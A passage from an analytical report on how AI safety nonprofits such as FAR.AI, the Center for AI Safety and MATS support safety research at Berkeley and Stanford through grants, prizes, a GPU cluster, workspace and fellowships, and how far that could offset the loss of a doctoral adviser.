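|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's research grants | $12 million fund | One of four listed grants | Coefficient Giving |
| SafeBench prizes | $250,000 | $50,000 to a Stanford team | Schmidt Sciences |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 256 GPUs | 15 of 52 listed projects | Not published |
| FAR.AI's workspace | $1.14 million in 2024 | Not published | Partly Open Philanthropy |
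| Assistant at CHAI | One person | One person | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |

### Grants and prizes

FAR.AI funds research grants to academics and independent researchers from a $12 million donation by Coefficient Giving, according to its *Programs* page. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates the donation to June 2024, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI lists four current grants but not their amounts. One supports Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that beat people at games such as chess and Go. The other three are at UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich.

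None of this money seems to have reached Berkeley in the first year. FAR.AI's 2024 tax return, reproduced on the charity-data site Siviq, shows $1.46 million in grants, all to recipients in Europe. FAR.AI therefore probably paid Tomlin's grant in 2025 or later. It ended 2024 with $14.8 million in donations restricted to particular purposes, so most of the grant fund was probably still unspent.

FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. A well-connected professor at Berkeley or Stanford can probably get a nomination, but a new assistant professor who has just switched to AI safety from another field may find it harder.

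The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 issue of the center's newsletter. One of the $50,000 prizes went to Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford. Andy Zhang, who was studying for both a law degree and a computer science doctorate, designed it with other students under Percy Liang, Dan Boneh and the law professor Daniel Ho, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

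A $50,000 prize is a useful sum for a student project. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would pay for twelve one-week experiments on eight GPUs. But it is only 40% of the lowest annual salary CHAI advertised for a research scientist, and a group receives it after finding another way to pay for the research.

Neither program gives away money that a spinout earned. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, sponsored SafeBench, and Coefficient Giving could have funded Tomlin directly. FAR.AI itself chooses the projects and administers the grants. That work is worth something if Coefficient Giving has too few people who can judge technical proposals, but it is worth much less than $12 million.

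### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The most valuable gift to the two universities has probably been computing time. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* describes a machine with 256 A100 GPUs, free to outside researchers working on machine learning safety. The machine has about as many chips as Stanford's Marlowe, though they are an older model. It also has its own support team, which is useful because campus groups are often short of engineers.

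The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, with 77 of those papers supported that year. The center doesn't publish the number of laboratories supported. Its website lists 16 professors as examples of the people it supports, two of them at Berkeley and two at Stanford.

The website also lists supported research projects. Of the 52 with named authors, at least 15 include a Berkeley or Stanford professor. Hendrycks, who runs the Center, is a co-author on only three of those 15, so the professors mostly seem to have used the chips for their own research. But the benefits were concentrated, with 11 of the 15 projects involving Dawn Song or David Wagner, a computer security researcher at Berkeley. None includes Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt or Percy Liang, though the list covers only about half of the 109 papers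 and may be missing some of their work.

The GPU time that Berkeley and Stanford receive may be worth about $485,000 a year, enough to pay three to four research scientists at the salaries CHAI advertised. This rough estimate assumes that the 256 GPUs run nonstop, providing 2.24 million GPU-hours a year, that outside researchers get half of that, and that the two universities' share of the time matches their share of the listed projects. They would then receive about 320,000 GPU-hours a year, valued at an assumed $1.50 an hour for this older chip. The true value could easily be half or double this estimate.

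New users now have less chance of getting access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. In an undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the Center said that limited capacity made the program "primarily for professors", and the form was closed to everyone. By September 2025, the Center was accepting new outside users only if they had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research. The cluster appears to still be running, since the Center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, featured it in November 2026.

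Cluster access that depends on a professor is a weak safeguard for students. If the professor leaves and has no replacement, a student may lose both an adviser and the best way to use the cluster.

### A desk in Berkeley and an assistant for Russell

FAR.AI runs FAR.Labs, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley. It hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and charges longer-term members enough to cover its costs. In 2024 the workspace and its programs cost $1.14 million and served 40 to 50 members, or about $25,000 per member. At that rate, a free four-week visit is worth about $2,000. A visit is probably worth more to an academic from another city than to a Berkeley professor, who already has an office nearby.

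Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this. Its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists a 2024 grant of $1.7 million over three years for the workspace, which would cover about half of its annual cost at the 2024 level. Another grant of $1.8 million over two years supports events and outreach.

Academics may value FAR.Labs mainly for the people they meet there. It holds a weekly seminar, but the four recordings that FAR.AI announced in *From Discovery to Deployment* feature speakers from Apollo Research, the Alignment Research Center, Timaeus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of which is a university. FAR.AI hasn't published how many of its members or visitors hold university posts, so the seminar may mostly serve people who already work at nonprofits.

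More than 300 researchers attended FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and FAR.AI planned another workshop in the Bay Area for winter 2026. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on computing hardware, and 14 of the 20 participants were professors. Students can meet collaborators at events like these, but they can also meet employers. Anca Dragan recruited for Google DeepMind in a talk that FAR.AI put online.

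The clearest case of a nonprofit taking over part of a professor's workload is at CHAI. Russell's assistant, J.P. Gonzales, works there but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), according to CHAI. He handles administration, travel, events and publicity for Russell and CHAI. BERI is not in the table of spinouts, though CHAI's Andrew Critch supports it.

If the assistant saves Russell five hours a week and he spends all of them on his eleven or more doctoral students, each gets up to 27 extra minutes a week. That would be a real improvement for a student who sees an adviser for an hour a week. But Russell may instead spend the time on his own research or public speaking, and CHAI describes the assistant's main purpose as supporting his research and advocacy.

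### Joint papers and free tools

Few of the Center for AI Safety's recent papers have professors from the two universities as co-authors. Its home page features nine papers, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. Only *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, has professors from Berkeley (Song) and Stanford (the economist Erik Brynjolfsson) as co-authors. It has 31 authors, some of whom may have done very little work on it. None of the five papers from 2026 seems to have a Berkeley or Stanford professor among its authors. The home page doesn't give affiliations, so the count could miss students.

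FAR.AI's page on Steinhardt lists one joint paper, from March 2023. The paper introduced the "tuned lens", a way to read a language model's provisional guess about the next word at each layer. The researchers tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than an earlier method. One paper with Steinhardt in more than three years is not many for an organization that published twelve papers in 2024, although other Berkeley or Stanford researchers may have worked on some of the rest.

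The number of Steinhardt's doctoral students who write papers with Transluce staff would be a better measure of what Transluce gives back to Berkeley than the number of joint papers, because any paper with Steinhardt's name on it already has a Berkeley co-author. Transluce could give those students experienced collaborators and engineers whom a university group can't afford.

Even academics who don't work with the spinouts can use what they release. The Center for AI Safety released HarmBench, which tests how well models resist harmful requests, and a set of 3,668 questions that measure knowledge useful for building weapons. A student who uses one of these can skip months of work. But the Center found that scores on most safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and the compute used to train it, so a student still needs someone to explain what a test really measures.

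The Center has produced a textbook and an online course, which had 240 participants in 2024. A university could build its own course around the textbook, which would help if a lecturer left suddenly, but someone on campus would still have to teach and grade it.

### Fellowships

Fellowships are the disputed case because they do some of what a university does. A fellow may later apply for a doctorate or decide that one is unnecessary.

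MATS (2026), the largest of the fellowships discussed here, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, so MATS made offers to between 5% and 6% of them. It first used a language model to screen out the weakest applications. For the empirical research track, it then gave each remaining applicant a score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

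The roughly 600 people with the highest scores could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. Doctoral admission in computer science works similarly. MATS and doctoral programs both want good researchers, so they are likely to want many of the same applicants.

Some mentors, such as Steinhardt, are professors. The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 20 mentors worked with 63 fellows that winter, or about three fellows per mentor. Now there are only slightly more fellows than mentors.

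If each fellowship lasts three months, a round of 120 MATS fellows provides 30 person-years of supervised research, compared with about 20 a year from all the doctoral students on CHAI's list. But no MATS fellow gets anything close to five years with one adviser.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on what fellows do afterwards, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and estimated that another 4.5%, or about 30 people, were at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

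These figures are rough. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, so the data exclude anyone who didn't list a fellowship there. People who stay in the field have more reason to list one, which would inflate the 80%. Clay also produced the figure quickly, with the help of AI tools and without a formal definition of a job in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that it was so high. Clay said MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni, which is some reassurance, though that figure also depends on who chooses to answer.

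About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought looked inefficient. One reader replied that some people need six months instead of three to change careers. For MATS the figure was only 7%, so most of its fellows seem to have moved on to something else.

### Do fellows go on to doctorates?

No fellowship has published the share of its alumni who go on to a doctorate. The 2025 MATS survey recorded whether the 123 respondents worked in academia, but MATS left that category out of its table of results. The table's frontier lab column is hard to believe. It lists all 18 people from the latest round at a frontier lab and 94% of them at an AI safety organization, which could both be true only if nearly all of them had joined a lab's safety team.

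An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. Most could therefore still have started a doctorate. At the time, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing independent research. One respondent was a first-year graduate student at Oxford who was continuing a project from MATS.

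There is no figure for how many fellows pause or leave a doctorate. In the winter 2023–24 round, 48% were studying for a degree, but that includes bachelor's and master's students. Another fellowship, PIBBS, is aimed at people with doctoral-level research experience, so it may be more likely to take people out of degree programs. A university loses very little when a student takes three months off and returns with a paper, but a student who never returns leaves an adviser with years of unfinished work.

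Fellowships give people several things that help with doctoral applications. In the MATS survey, 32 respondents said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 said a reference from a mentor had helped them. These answers probably overstate the benefits, since satisfied alumni are more likely to respond, as MATS acknowledges. A fellow whose mentor is a professor may also have met a future adviser.

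The same advantages help people get jobs without a doctorate. FAR.AI paid one research scientist and one research engineer about $135,000 each in 2024, according to its tax return. That is far more than a doctoral stipend and well within the range CHAI advertised for a research scientist. Some fellows who receive an offer like that will reasonably decide not to spend five years on a degree.

Suppose 120 fellows finish a round and 80% work in AI safety, just over half of them (about 50 people) at nonprofits. If one in five of those at nonprofits would otherwise have started or finished a doctorate, universities lose ten students. To offset that loss, the fellowship would have to lead ten other fellows into doctorates they would not otherwise have started. Neither the number lost nor the number gained is known, and Clay was still looking for collaborators to help estimate what fellows would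 have done without the fellowship.

The career data suggest that fellowships draw people away from doctoral programs more than they lead people into them. But whether they reduce or increase applications, they probably have little effect on the number of doctorates, because the safety groups have more good applicants than advisers. If ten fellows don't apply, other people can usually take their places, although the replacements may be less interested in safety.

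Professors who spend time with fellows have less for their other students, and could admit fewer doctoral students as a result. But a fellowship also lets a professor see how someone works for three months before agreeing to supervise them for five years, which could prevent some bad matches.

### Can this help replace an adviser?

If a professor with five or six doctoral students leaves and isn't replaced, the remaining safety advisers would have to take on five or six more students between them for the university to train as many as before. At Berkeley, Russell already has a large group, and Steinhardt has a nonprofit to run. More computing power or a $50,000 prize wouldn't give either of them enough time to advise the extra students.

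The spinouts help the universities mainly by improving the training of the students who remain. A student with access to 256 GPUs can run experiments that would otherwise be impossible on campus, and one who meets collaborators at FAR.Labs may write better papers. But these benefits go mostly to students who already have an adviser.

The fellowships come closest to offering a substitute, because they show that about 100 people are willing to mentor beginners. If one in ten of them guided a doctoral student through a whole degree, they would together advise ten students, nearly twice as many as a typical professor. A Berkeley professor in a related subject could take formal responsibility for each thesis. But most mentors signed up for a few months, and some would change jobs before their student finished.

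### The same few donors

Academics who have received this help have written little about its limits. When Cybench won its prize, Zhang said the team appreciated the recognition, and Ho said the award showed the value of rigorous, policy-relevant research. Neither mentioned what the money would pay for. Researchers have good reason not to complain publicly about donors whose money they may want again, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that they are satisfied.

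One risk is that the spinouts and the campus groups depend on the same donors. Schmidt Sciences paid for the SafeBench prizes, decides through its grants which new users can join the Center for AI Safety's cluster, and is one of the main supporters of FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving pays for FAR.AI's grants to academics, has supported its workspace and events, and has funded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. If either foundation lost interest in AI safety, a professor could lose a grant in the same year that the spinouts cut their help.

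Spinouts can also compete with universities for this money. The AI Safety Fund, which the frontier labs' industry group supports, chose FAR.AI as a grantee alongside the California Institute of Technology and Morgan State University, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A grant to FAR.AI from a fund like this leaves less for university groups, unless having more good applicants leads the donor to give more in total.

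FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start training at least 20 fellows annually. Some of the money may return to campuses as grants or fellowships, but much of it will pay for jobs that graduates might take instead of academic posts. In 2024, FAR.AI spent $1.46 million on grants to other researchers and $7.1 million on everything else.
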